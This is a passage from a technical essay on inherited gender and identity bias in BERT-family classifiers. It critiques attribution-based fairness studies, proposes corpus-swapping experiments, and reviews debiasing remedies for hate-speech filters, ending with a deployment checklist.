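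*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) instead compares attributions from hate-speech classifiers with the words that people marked as their reasons. It averages the agreement for each demographic group and subtracts the lowest average from the highest. RoBERTa classified better than BERT but still had a substantial gap. This measure can be used for more than gender, but it grows with the number of groups even when their true averages are equal. With ten such groups, each measured with a standard error of 0.02, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.06. Attributions can also agree with people's reasons without being faithful to the model.

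### How a perfect explanation can produce a gap

In GECO, gender is the label, so any difference between female and male sentences is also a difference between two classes. This alone can create a large gap in comprehensiveness.

Take a matched pair from the all-words data and suppose that both explanations are perfect, so that the highest-scoring words are exactly the gendered ones. Removing them leaves the same text in both cases, for example "prepares dinner in the kitchen". Let q be the probability of "female" that the classifier gives to this remainder. If it was almost certain about both full sentences, then

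comprehensiveness of the female explanation ≈ 1 − q

comprehensiveness of the male explanation ≈ 1 − (1 − q) = q

The female and male explanations score the same only if q is 0.5. If q is 0.05, the female explanation scores 0.95 and the male one 0.05, although both identify the right words.

Training does nothing to keep q near 0.5, because every training sentence contains a gendered word. With two labels, the classifier can learn to detect only female words and predict "male" whenever it finds none. A male sentence then contains no positive evidence for an attribution method to highlight. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, observed something similar in classifiers that detected statements about cause and effect. When a text contained no such statement, attribution methods gave more weight to punctuation and words like "the".

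The effect sizes in the study by Dhaini and colleagues fit this account. For FairBERTa on the all-words data, the saliency gap in soft comprehensiveness averaged 15.63 standard deviations, with a spread of 26.83 between runs. A gap that large requires the scores within each gender to be almost identical, as they would be if the classifier gave the same default answer to nearly every damaged sentence. The default could also differ between runs. For GPT-2, all five runs had a significant gap on the same measure, but the average was only 0.04, so the gap must have favoured women in some runs and men in others. (The column headings in the appendix table of these effect sizes seem to be out of order. The figures here come from the column headed "Sens.", because its counts match those for soft comprehensiveness in the main results.)

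An auditor can still learn from how q varies across sentences. If q is 0.05 for every sentence, the classifier has a default answer. If q is 0.7 for kitchen scenes and 0.2 for garage scenes, the classifier associates places with gender.

The simplest control for class asymmetry is a task in which both genders appear under both labels, such as classifying sentences as past or present tense. If gender has to be the label, the developer can retrain with the same random seed but swap the two outputs, so that "male" gets the starting weights that "female" had before. If the attribution gap between the genders then reverses, it came from those weights rather than from the words.

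Dhaini and colleagues found far fewer gaps in the softer measures where gender was not the label. More than 95 per cent of those comparisons were significant on GECO, but under 40 per cent were on COMPAS and under 20 per cent on the stereotype sentences. They attribute the decline to gender having less influence on those tasks, but class asymmetry would also produce it.

Male and female defendants in COMPAS also differ in their records, which makes it harder to tell whether a skewed attribution comes from the stated gender or from the rest of the record. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, show how to separate these effects. They had language models turn SHAP scores into written explanations of decisions such as a refused loan, with the applicant's group stated, withheld or swapped. Differences in faithfulness came from the applicants' other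 characteristics, while differences in tone and in how much the text explained came from the stated group. The same swap would work on COMPAS, by changing only "male" to "female" in each record. Dhaini and colleagues avoided this because an altered record has no true label, but an auditor could explain the predicted label instead.

### Problems with counting significant gaps

Dhaini and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether scores in one group tend to be higher than in the other and assumes the groups are independent. The groups in GECO are not independent, because every female sentence has a male counterpart. Ignoring this pairing usually makes a test too conservative, because much larger differences between sentences can hide a small but consistent difference within pairs. The choice of test is therefore unlikely to explain why so many gaps were significant, and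 a paired test might have found more.

A bigger problem is that the test counts each sentence as a repetition, although all the sentences are explained with a single trained model. A significant result therefore means that the gap would probably persist with more sentences, but not that it would persist with another model. With 322 test sentences per gender, a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations is enough for significance. Even the five training runs may not always be separate evidence. For TinyBERT on the stereotype sentences, the effect sizes do not vary between runs on any measure except sensitivity, as would happen if the tables counted one result five times.

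The comparison between pre-trained and from-scratch models has another weakness. Dhaini and colleagues trained all the weights on GECO for 50 passes, with a learning rate that started at 0.001. Typical rates for fine-tuning BERT are 20 to 50 times lower. The study doesn't give a batch size, but with 32 sentences per batch there would be about 4,000 steps. Since the rate falls steadily to zero, each weight could move by up to about

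4,000 × 0.0005 = 2

That is many times the typical size of BERT's weights, so fine-tuning could have overwritten much of what the models had learned in pre-training. Dhaini and colleagues mention that after one pass the models did hardly better than guessing, which would be consistent with this. If little of the pre-training was left, the identical counts of 343 come from two models that were both close to trained from scratch, and they are weak evidence about what pre-training does at an ordinary learning rate.

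Their BERT also seems to differ from the one in *GECOBench*. They list 167 million weights, which matches multilingual BERT rather than the original English BERT with its 110 million.

### Other causes and their controls

| Possible cause | Control | Sign that it was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Class asymmetry | Use labels that both genders share | The gap disappears |
| Word frequency | Swap in rarer words of the same gender | Scores change about as much as when gender changes |
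| Tokenisation | Compare only pairs with equal numbers of tokens | The gap disappears |
| Random seed | Repeat the pre-training as well as the fine-tuning | The gap changes size or side |
| Model size | Vary size and pre-training separately | The gap follows size |
| Suppressor effects | Delete the word and its suspected partner, separately and together | Each deletion changes the output, but deleting both does not |

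#### Words the method prefers

"He" is much more common than "she" in BERT's corpora, so their vectors may differ in ways unrelated to stereotypes. Attribution methods can also favour certain tokens when there is nothing to explain. Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as commas and full stops, with random labels. Neither model could learn the task, yet some tokens and positions received the highest attribution score more often than others.

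On a scale from 0 to 1, saliency's preference for certain positions in BERT scored between 0.39 and 0.53 on the three datasets, against 0.11 to 0.23 for integrated gradients. ModernBERT had less position bias on two of the datasets but a stronger preference for particular tokens on all three. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency stayed near zero for every method, so neither metric revealed these biases. In matched pairs like GECO's, the effect of position should mostly cancel out, but a preference for "he" over "she" would not. Both models were pre-trained, so that preference could come from pre-training. Repeating the experiment with random weights would show whether it does.

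Before comparing genders, an auditor should measure how much a model's output changes when the wording changes but the gender does not. *Counter-GAP* (2023), a test of how models resolve pronouns, does this by comparing a model's answers to several versions of the same passage. BERT-base was inconsistent in 16.0 per cent of cases when the gender stayed the same and in 20.8 per cent when it changed. Only the 4.8-point difference is evidence of gender bias, so a study without this control would have overstated the bias more than fourfold. The equivalent control for attributions is to replace "she" with several female names of different frequencies and record how much the score of "kitchen" changes.

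A stricter control removes gender from the task. The researcher replaces the female words with one made-up token and the male words with another, gives both tokens random vectors, and fine-tunes again. If a gap of similar size appears between the two tokens, the researcher does not need gender to explain the original gap.

Tokenisation affects some measures directly. The highest possible Gini index for n tokens is 1 − 1/n, so it rises from 0.83 to 0.86 if BERT splits one word of a six-word sentence into two pieces. If BERT splits a female form more often than the male one, the explanation for the female form would seem more concentrated.

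#### Model size and the one-layer control

Dhaini and colleagues suggest that larger models are less prone to gaps, because RoBERTa-large had the fewest on COMPAS. But its recognition rates on that dataset were exactly 0 and 1, which suggests that it gave every defendant the same label. If so, it had learned nothing and is poor evidence about the effect of size. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared four sizes of BERT, from 29 to 334 million weights, for how strongly they linked jobs with gender. In pronoun resolution, the correlations with US job statistics were 0.28, 0.28, 0.43 and 0.37 from the smallest model to the largest, and the other tests showed no systematic trend either. These figures concern predictions, and attributions might behave differently.

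The one-layer model in *GECOBench* is a weak control for pre-training because it is also smaller than BERT and was trained for 200 passes through the data, against 20 for BERT. Adding a full-size BERT trained from scratch and a one-layer model pre-trained on ordinary text would complete the comparison. If both pre-trained models had less correct attributions than the from-scratch models of the same size, size could not explain the difference.

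Even a full-size BERT trained from scratch isn't an ideal control, because it learns very little English from a few thousand sentences. Its vector for "kitchen" starts out random and may never mean much, so the word may have little effect on the classifier's predictions. Pre-training gives the word both a meaning and a gender association, and either could make attributions less correct. A fair comparison needs two models that have both learned English, but from texts with different gender patterns.

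#### Words that cancel something else

*GECOBench* gives two possible reasons why the attributions fell short, bias in the model and suppressor variables. The subject-only data contains likely suppressors, such as "aunt". The word appears in both the female and the male version of a sentence, so it doesn't predict the label, but a classifier that reacts to female words in general has to offset its effect. This could happen with or without pre-training, and the all-words data avoids it by changing such words too.

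Suppression and pre-training can both contribute to the same skewed attribution, however. In the earlier example, where "stove" cancels the female lean of "kitchen", the score on "stove" is a suppressor effect, but it would not exist without the association from the corpus. Deleting words can reveal the cancellation, but finding its source requires changing the corpus.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

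The most convincing test would change the gender pattern in the corpus and leave everything else the same:

1. Copy the pre-training corpus and exchange all the gendered words, including names, in a randomly chosen half of the documents. Kitchens then appear about equally often near women and men.
2. Pre-train a set of BERT models on each corpus, with the same vocabulary, settings and starting weights, so that each model has a partner trained on the other corpus.
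3. Fine-tune all of them in the same way on balanced sentences, once with gender as the label and once with a label unrelated to gender.
4. Compute attributions with identical settings and record how much falls on the unaltered words, separately for female and male sentences.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Pre-training corpus | Share on unaltered words, female | Share on unaltered words, male | Gap | Average |
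|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Balanced | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

The asymmetry in the corpus would then account for 0.08 of the disparity and 0.04 of the general loss of correctness. The remaining gap of 0.02 would have to come from something both sets of models share, such as the attribution method or the tokeniser. If the gap were 0.10 in both rows, the asymmetry in the corpus would not be the cause, regardless of what probes had found in the weights.

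If the extra attribution comes from a stereotype in the original corpus, it should fall on words that appear there mostly near one gender, like "kitchen", and not on full stops. The researcher could also count these pairings in the corpus and check whether the words with the most uneven counts show the largest change in attribution.

Swapping gendered words in half the documents equalises both the number of mentions of women and men and the roles they appear in. To separate these effects, a third corpus could be made by removing sentences about men until the numbers match, which leaves the roles unchanged. A fourth could be made by swapping the gendered words in every document. If the corpus caused the attribution gap, the gap should reverse in a model trained on this fourth corpus.

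### The closest experiments so far

Webster and colleagues came close to this design in 2020 with Zari, a version of BERT-large pre-trained on text with gendered words swapped. They compared it with the ordinary model on three tasks. For the first two, they report the correlation between the model's gender preference for a job and the share of women in that job. For the third, they report the slope of the line relating the gap in recognition rates to the share of women in each occupation.

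| Task | Ordinary BERT-large | Swapped text |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving pronouns | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Judging whether sentences mean the same | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Classifying biographies by occupation | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Accuracy hardly changed. The swapped text reduced the link between gender and jobs in the first two tasks but not in the biographies, where the labelled data has its own gender imbalance. Steed and colleagues also found that changing the encoder did little to reduce bias in the biographies task.

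A single pre-trained model of each kind gives only weak evidence about the effects of pre-training. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pre-trained BERT-base 25 times, each time with different starting weights and a different order of the training text. On the pronoun task, the correlation with job statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, while accuracy barely changed. The same training procedure can therefore produce a model with a weak association or a strong one. Both *GECOBench* and Dhaini and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning, always from the same downloaded copy of each pre-trained model, so their results may partly reflect that copy.

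Sellam and colleagues then pre-trained another 25 models on text in which they had randomly swapped the pronouns. The average correlation was 0.192, compared with 0.423 for the ordinary models, though they did not test this difference directly. They also tried a shorter treatment, giving each ordinary model 50,000 further training steps on the swapped text. This lowered the average correlation to 0.261, a significant reduction (p = 0.001) when they compared each model with its own earlier version.

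Their statistical method accounts for both sources of chance by repeatedly resampling the models and the test examples. With this method, the difference between full pre-training on swapped text and the less compute-intensive treatment was not significant (p = 0.132). When they resampled only the models and treated the 60 test occupations as fixed, the p-value fell to 0.005. An attribution study that resampled only its sentences could be similarly overconfident because it would ignore chance variation between models.

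This is good evidence that the gender pattern in a corpus causes part of the bias in a model's predictions, but the study differs from the experiment described above in three ways. Only the pronouns were swapped, so first names and words like "mother" kept their associations. The models trained on swapped text had at most 20 hidden words per passage, compared with 80 for the ordinary models. The study also measured predictions rather than attributions. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have computed attributions for matched models of this kind.

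The computing required need not be prohibitive. Each of the original pre-training runs took about 1,728 hours of computing on Google's TPU chips, but 50,000 further steps take only 2.5 per cent of that, or about 43 hours. Those steps achieved roughly 70 per cent of the reduction that full pre-training on swapped text did. Sellam and colleagues have released their 25 ordinary models, so a research group could continue training one copy of each on swapped text and another on unchanged text for the same number of steps, fine-tune both on GECO, and compare how much attribution falls on words like "kitchen".

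## Finding and reducing inherited bias in a working classifier

Few developers can pre-train dozens of models to learn where a bias came from. When users complain that a comment filter removes harmless comments about Islam or homosexuality, its developer has the narrower task of finding the words that trigger the removals and stopping the filter from reacting to them, without letting more abuse through.

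### From a complaint to a list of words

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) carried out an early audit of this kind in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. They fine-tuned BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and separately on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

To find suspect words, they trained a simple word-counting classifier on the Gab posts and picked 25 identity terms from the words with the largest weights, among them "muslim", "black" and "homosexual". They then explained BERT's own predictions with a method called sampling and occlusion. It masks a word and records how far the score for "hate" falls. It repeats this after replacing the neighbouring words with others that a language model proposes, and averages the results:

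φ(w) = average of [s(x) − s(x without w)] over the sampled neighbours

Here, s is the classifier's raw score for "hate". The resampling keeps the effect of an adjacent insult out of the attribution for "muslim".

"Jews", "islam", "mexican" and "muslim" were among the 20 words with the highest average scores, alongside slurs. These scores don't necessarily show a fault. If hateful posts on Gab mention these groups more often than other posts do, the words help predict the label, and the data-centric standard would count their scores as correct. Kennedy and colleagues therefore tested the classifier on 12,500 New York Times texts containing the 25 terms, assuming that none was hateful apart from quotations. The Gab classifier flagged 22 per cent of them. A fine-tuned BERT flagged, for example, a remark about ethnic hatred among Africans.

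Every text in the collection contains identity terms, so an auditor can't tell from the collection alone how many of the false alarms came from the terms and how many from news about war and crime. The auditor can find out by swapping the terms.

### Swapping the terms and counting the errors

Suppose a filter gives "I'm Muslim and I run a bakery" a probability of 0.82 of being toxic. With "Christian" the probability is 0.10, and with "Jewish" it is 0.20. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, measure what they call individual unfairness as the distance between the original probability and the average of the swapped ones:

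|0.82 − (0.10 + 0.20)/2| = 0.67

When two sentences differ only in the group they name, that term must have caused any difference in the classifier's output. But some swaps also change the correct answer. "Muslims fast during Ramadan" becomes false if "Muslims" is replaced with "Christians", and a stereotype that is abusive about one group may be merely odd about another. The auditor should read the pairs with the largest differences before counting them as faults.

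The second part of the test compares error rates on real comments. If the filter flags 20 of 200 harmless comments that mention Muslims, its false positive rate for those comments is 10 per cent, with a standard error of about 2 points. That is clearly higher than a rate of 2 per cent for all harmless comments. But real comments about two groups differ in more than the group's name, so their error rates can differ even when swapping the names doesn't change the filter's output.

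### Whether attributions pick out the biased predictions

Wang and colleagues tested how well attributions predict individual unfairness. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on two collections of online comments that mention race, gender or religion, leaving out comments with slurs. They took the identity term's attribution score for each prediction and checked whether predictions with high scores also had high unfairness. The table shows some of their results for BERT and race. Comprehensiveness, the faithfulness measure described earlier, is given in percentage points.

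| Method | Correlation with unfairness | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each word in turn, signs dropped | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Removing each word in turn, signs kept | 0.62 | 13.16 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 4.50 |
| Integrated gradients, length of the vector | 0.57 | 4.81 |
| Saliency, length of the gradient | 0.50 | 4.82 |
| DecompX, which traces each token through the layers | 0.40 | 16.08 |
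| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 5.99 |
| Saliency, mean of the gradient's numbers | 0.06 | 0.77 |

The best methods find biased predictions, though a correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Faithfulness poorly predicted which methods would work. DecompX had the highest comprehensiveness of the methods listed but only a middling correlation. Comprehensiveness depends on the ranking of all the words, while this test concerns only the identity term.

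Word removal succeeds partly because deleting "Muslim" is nearly the same experiment as replacing it, as the test does. Swapping takes less computation. Removing every word in turn took 0.33 seconds per comment on a high-end GPU, or about 92 hours for a million comments, while a swap needs only one or two extra runs of the classifier. If the auditor already has a list of terms, swapping them is the better test. Attributions are more useful for finding words that are not on the list.

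Attributions also failed as a way to choose between models. Wang and colleagues ranked seven versions of each encoder, one ordinary and six with different remedies, by their average attribution on identity terms. No attribution method worked as well as simply measuring individual unfairness on a few hundred validation comments. Their explanation is that a remedy changes the attributions, so scores from two differently trained models aren't on the same scale.

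For gaps in error rates, even the simple alternative did no better than chance, possibly because the samples were small. With 200 harmless comments per group and a false positive rate near 10 per cent, the gap between two groups has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is larger than the half-point gap measured for race in the ordinary BERT.

People had mixed success judging bias from attributions. In a small study with 48 comments, annotators rated how much each prediction seemed to rest on racial bias. Their ratings correlated at 0.43 with measured unfairness when they saw unsigned word-removal scores, but at only 0.12 when they saw one version of input times gradient, which they had rated the easiest to interpret. The sample is too small to rank the methods, but the results are a reason to avoid choosing an explanation just because it looks clear.

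### What a clean attribution does not rule out

An auditor who finds low attribution scores on identity terms such as "she" or "Muslim" and looks no further could miss a filter's reaction to words such as "housewife" or "mosque". Jeyaraj and Delany (2025), in *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, trained BERT to recognise gender stereotypes and found that over 95 per cent of the words picked out by four attribution methods were not gendered words. Most were adjectives and verbs about character and roles. Jeyaraj and Delany also report that the methods rarely picked out pronouns, but they had discarded the scores of stopwords, which usually include "he" and "she".

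A developer can also train a model to give identity terms low attribution scores, either deliberately or as a side effect of reducing bias. Wang and colleagues checked for this in BERT models they had trained to rely less on racial terms. Attention weights became much worse at revealing biased predictions, especially when the training had targeted attention, but removing words still revealed them. An auditor should therefore use a method that the training did not use.

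### Rewriting the corpus

Developers can intervene as early as the pre-training corpus. Webster and colleagues did this for Zari by swapping gendered words in its training text. But swapping words from a simple list causes mistakes. One rule-based tool turned "kiss her friends cheek" into "kiss him friends cheek".

Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, trained a text generator to do the rewriting instead. Crowdworkers first wrote 98,583 examples, about 70 per cent on gender and the rest on race or age. The generator takes a passage, a word such as "her" and a target such as "man", and changes all the words that refer to the same person. The researchers ran it over RoBERTa's 160 gigabytes of training text, choosing one demographic word at random in each block of 256 tokens. They then trained FairBERTa from scratch on the rewritten text, using 256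 GPUs for 500,000 steps.

FairBERTa matched RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary language tasks. Its CrowS-Pairs score was closer than RoBERTa's to the ideal of 50 for gender (51.5 versus 55.0) but further from it for race (57.6 versus 53.9). Its attributions still differed between women and men in most of the tests on GECO.

In its most useful experiment, the team rewrote the corpus, the labelled task data, both or neither. The table shows the average percentage of predictions, over five tasks, that changed when the generator altered the demographic words in the test texts.

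| Size of corpus | Neither rewritten | Corpus only | Task data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.39 |
| 160 GB | 4.66 | 3.57 | 3.23 | 3.19 |

With the 160-gigabyte corpus, rewriting the task data alone achieved 1.43 points of the 1.47-point reduction, using a tiny fraction of the computation. Each step contributed to the reduction when the corpus was 16 gigabytes. The 16-gigabyte comparison is cleaner because the team trained both models itself, whereas it used the published RoBERTa for the 160-gigabyte comparison. The same generator rewrote the training and test texts, so a model could look fairer partly because it had been trained on the generator's phrasing.

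Rewriting also introduces factual errors, such as changing Queen Victoria to King Victor. Qian and colleagues warn against using it for tasks such as detecting misinformation. They also caution that the name FairBERTa doesn't mean the model is fair.

### Debiasing a model that already exists

Downloading a finished model and continuing its training on swapped text takes much less compute than training one from scratch. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar did this to BERT-base, its score on the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs fell from 58.02 to 51.15. The model scored the more stereotyped sentence higher in 134 of the 262 pairs, down from 152.

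They also tried other treatments and compared the CrowS-Pairs scores with how easily a probe could recover gender from the last layer. Extra dropout randomly switches off more of the network during training.

| Model and treatment | CrowS-Pairs, gender | Compression of gender |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, untreated | 58.0 | 23.47 |
| BERT-base, further training with extra dropout | 57.3 | 24.63 |
| BERT-large, untreated | 55.3 | 23.08 |
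| BERT-large, further training on swapped text | 56.9 | 20.34 |
| BERT-large, pre-trained on swapped text | 53.8 | 11.98 |

Extra dropout slightly improved BERT-base's CrowS-Pairs score but made gender easier to recover from its vectors. Further training on gender-swapped text worsened BERT-large's score but made gender harder to recover. Only pre-training on gender-swapped text greatly reduced the encoded gender, and it changed the CrowS-Pairs score by just 1.5 points, half the standard error. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that treatment after pre-training has limited effect on the vectors. That is a fair reading, but higher compression, which indicates that gender is easier to recover, does not necessarily mean a stronger stereotype, because the probe may only be detecting pronouns.

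Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, used a probe that avoids this ambiguity. They trained it on gendered words and applied it to words like "nurse" and "engineer" in sentences containing no gendered word from their list. Significant gender information remained in models that had gone through three well-known treatments. No treatment on its own consistently reduced bias in classifying biographies or comments.

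One of the treatments, SentDebias, removes a gender direction from the model's final vectors but leaves its internal layers unchanged. In a pronoun ranking test, this removes the gender from "he" and "she", so the model can't favour either one for "doctor". The resulting good score is misleading because "doctor" keeps its gender association.

### An extra fine-tuning step

Developers can also reduce bias between pre-training and the final task. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on one hate-speech dataset with a penalty on identity terms. They then removed the classification layer and fine-tuned the encoder on another dataset without the penalty. One team could do the first step and share the encoder with developers who have no list of identity terms.

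The table shows results for a classifier of Gab posts. F1 combines the share of hateful posts that the classifier finds with the share of its flagged posts that are hateful. The gap is the sum of the absolute differences between each identity term's false positive rate and the overall rate, measured on 77,000 template sentences.

| Training | F1 | Gap across terms | New York Times texts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
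| Gab only | 49.6 | 20.0 | 72.1% |
| Stormfront without a penalty, then Gab | 47.8 | 14.0 | 66.7% |
| Stormfront with a penalty, then Gab | 49.9 | 12.2 | 75.3% |
| Gab only, with a penalty | 43.4 | 4.2 | 81.2% |

The extra step reduced the gap from 20.0 to 12.2 without lowering F1. But most of the reduction also appears in the second row, where the model was trained on the Stormfront data without the penalty. More training data may therefore account for much of the reduction. The last row has by far the smallest gap, but F1 drops by 6 points.

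Jin and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why the effect survives. After the first step, identity terms have little influence, and the gradient of that influence with respect to the encoder's weights is also small, so early updates in the second step change the influence very little.

The method failed in other settings. On a pronoun task, the performance gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences was 8.0 points after ordinary training and 9.3 after the extra step. Attempts to reduce three kinds of bias at once were unstable. The researchers recommend measuring bias again after the final fine-tuning.

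### Editing the labelled comments

A developer who controls the task data can add a copy of each comment with the group swapped and the label unchanged, so that the identity term alone doesn't predict the label. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, this lowered individual unfairness in all 24 comparisons with ordinarily trained encoders. The effect on error rates was less favorable, for example in the results for BERT and race.

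| Task data | Accuracy | Individual unfairness | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78.4% | 3.17 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Equal numbers for each group and label | 78.0% | 4.43 | 2.4 | 10.6 |
| Swapped copies | 76.8% | 0.50 | 5.9 | 18.5 |

Swapping cut unfairness to a sixth of its original level but widened both error gaps. The false positive gap for race grew in all eight comparisons that the study's results allow, so the increase wasn't specific to one model. For religion, that gap shrank in seven of the eight.

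The study doesn't explain the wider gaps, but a suppressor effect could. Suppose harmless comments about Black people more often discuss police violence, and words like "shooting" raise the toxicity score. An ordinary classifier can learn to offset this when "black" appears. A classifier trained on swapped copies can't, because the term no longer helps predict the label, so the extra false alarms remain. A developer has to decide which measure matters more for the people affected, and the false positive gap is hard to ignore on a platform where people complain that harmless comments disappear.

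Deleting identity terms from both the training and the test data is simpler still. Kennedy and colleagues found that this reduced false alarms on the New York Times texts from 22 to 10 per cent, but the classifier also detected fewer of the hateful Gab posts, 60 per cent instead of 67. Deletion also has to include less obvious words, as the removal of 75 proxy words from biographies showed.

### Retraining the embeddings

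*GECOBench* found the most correct attributions when training changed the embedding layer, so this layer is an obvious one to retrain or fine-tune. But a comment filter needs a much larger vocabulary than GECO's sentences contain. Words missing from the labelled comments would keep random vectors if the developer retrained the embeddings from scratch, or their old associations if the developer fine-tuned the existing ones.

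A compromise is to reset only the rows of identity terms, which Jin and colleagues set to zero before fine-tuning. On Gab, the gap across terms fell from 20.0 to 12.0 and the share of New York Times texts the filter passed rose from 72 to 83 per cent, but F1 dropped from 49.6 to 43.8. On Stormfront, F1 also fell, and the filter passed slightly fewer New York Times texts. A few thousand comments may not be enough for the filter to relearn what "Muslim" means. The remaining gap could come from the labelled data, the attention layers or words not on the list.

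### Penalising the attribution

Instead of deleting the terms, a developer can keep them and penalise the classifier for relying on them. Kennedy and colleagues added the squared attribution of each identity term to the training loss:

L = L_task + α × Σ φ(w)²

A larger α makes the penalty stronger. These are their averages over ten training runs on Gab.

| Version | Hateful posts found | F1 | New York Times texts passed |
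|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 66.8% | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| Identity terms deleted | 60.1% | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.0% | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 69.4% | 66.7 | 90.1% |

The model trained with the strong penalty reduced false alarms as much as deletion did and found 9 percentage points more of the hateful posts. Its F1 is close to ordinary BERT's, given that results varied by about 3 points between runs. But the New York Times texts contain the same 25 terms that the penalty covers, so the test doesn't measure the penalty's effect on other terms.

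This penalty constrains the classifier's behaviour, because φ measures how the output changes when the word is removed, but the association can remain in the encoder. For example, a filter might add up the word vectors in a text, take the dot product of the sum with a pair of weights, and label the text "toxic" if the result is positive. Suppose a common insult is (5, 0), "gay" is (3, 1) and "lesbian" is (3, 0), and the penalty applies only to "gay".

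| Weights | Insult | "gay" | "lesbian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty: (1, 0) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| After the penalty: (1, −3) | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The attribution on "gay" is now zero, and the filter no longer reacts to the word. But all the vectors are unchanged. "Lesbian" still pushes comments toward removal, and a developer who reuses the encoder with a new classification layer brings back the old association.

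A penalty on gradients can fail more completely, because training can improve the explanation without changing how much the filter relies on a word. The gradient of the probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Training can therefore shrink the attribution of "gay" about 25-fold by making the filter more confident, even if the word still adds 3 to the log-odds. Removing the word and measuring the change in log-odds would show that the filter still relies on it.

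Wang and colleagues obtained better overall results by choosing α to balance accuracy and fairness. Most of their penalties narrowed the gap in false negatives. In BERT, however, the penalty based on integrated gradients reduced the racial gap in false negatives from 8.9 to 2.1 points but increased the gap in false positives from 1.0 to 3.3. They also report that combining a penalty with swapped copies brought individual unfairness almost to zero, but they don't give the accuracy of those models, and a filter that passed every comment with the same probability would also score zero.

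### Penalising concentrated attention

Lists of identity terms are never complete. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, avoid them by encouraging every token to draw on more of its context. If a_ij is the attention that token i pays to token j, the spread of its attention is the entropy

H_i = −Σ_j a_ij ln a_ij

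A token that attends equally to four tokens has an entropy of 1.39. One that gives 97 per cent of its attention to itself and 1 per cent to each of the others has 0.17. The method averages the entropy over the tokens in each layer and subtracts α times the sum over layers from the training loss, so wider attention lowers the loss. (Before computing the entropy, the researchers apply a second normalising step, which squeezes the two values in this example to 1.39 and 1.28. The penalty may therefore need a large α to have much effect.)

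A test on English misogyny detection measured how often a hateful template sentence containing a given term scored higher than a harmless one containing the same term. Chance is 50 per cent. Ordinary BERT reached 71.0 per cent, BERT with Kennedy's penalty 78.1 per cent, and BERT with the attention penalty 80.1 per cent. Removing only "woman" and "women" from the list for Kennedy's penalty lowered its result to 68.6 per cent, below that of ordinary BERT.

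The advantage doesn't appear in every test. On the Italian version of the test, every method measured this way scored below 50, so none could distinguish hateful templates from harmless ones. Wang and colleagues found that the attention penalty lowered individual unfairness in only two of 12 comparisons on one set of comments and six of 12 on another.

Attention entropy may be more useful for finding words to test. Attanasio and colleagues listed the words with the lowest attention entropy in an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, and the English list included "girls" and "stupid" but also "trying", which few people would have thought of.

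### A checklist for a deployed filter

1. Before changing the model, write down the largest acceptable gap in false positive rates for any group and the largest acceptable share of missed abuse aimed at that group. It is too easy to move these limits once the results are in.
2. Collect real comments from the platform that mention each group, both harmless and abusive, and have people label them without seeing the filter's answer. With 400 harmless comments and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 7 per cent. A limit of 1 point needs far more comments.
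3. Record overall accuracy and both error rates for each group. Then swap the identity terms and record the change in log-odds. Swap in other words for the same group as well, to see how much the output varies when the group stays the same.
4. Average the attributions by word, using at least two methods, one of which removes words. Add any surprising words to the list and test them by swapping.
5. Start with a remedy that leaves the encoder's pre-training alone, such as swapped copies or a penalty. Train the ordinary and the altered version several times each, with different random seeds. Try another encoder if the problem persists.
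6. Repeat the measurements in step 3 on comments that played no part in training or in choosing α. Include some identity terms that were deliberately left off the penalty list.
7. Repeat the attributions with a method that the training did not penalise. If an identity term still scores highly, look for comments in which it changes the decision.
8. Stop the deployment if the upper end of the interval for any group's false positive gap exceeds the limit from step 1, or if the same is true of its missed abuse. A clean attribution is no reason to overrule either result.
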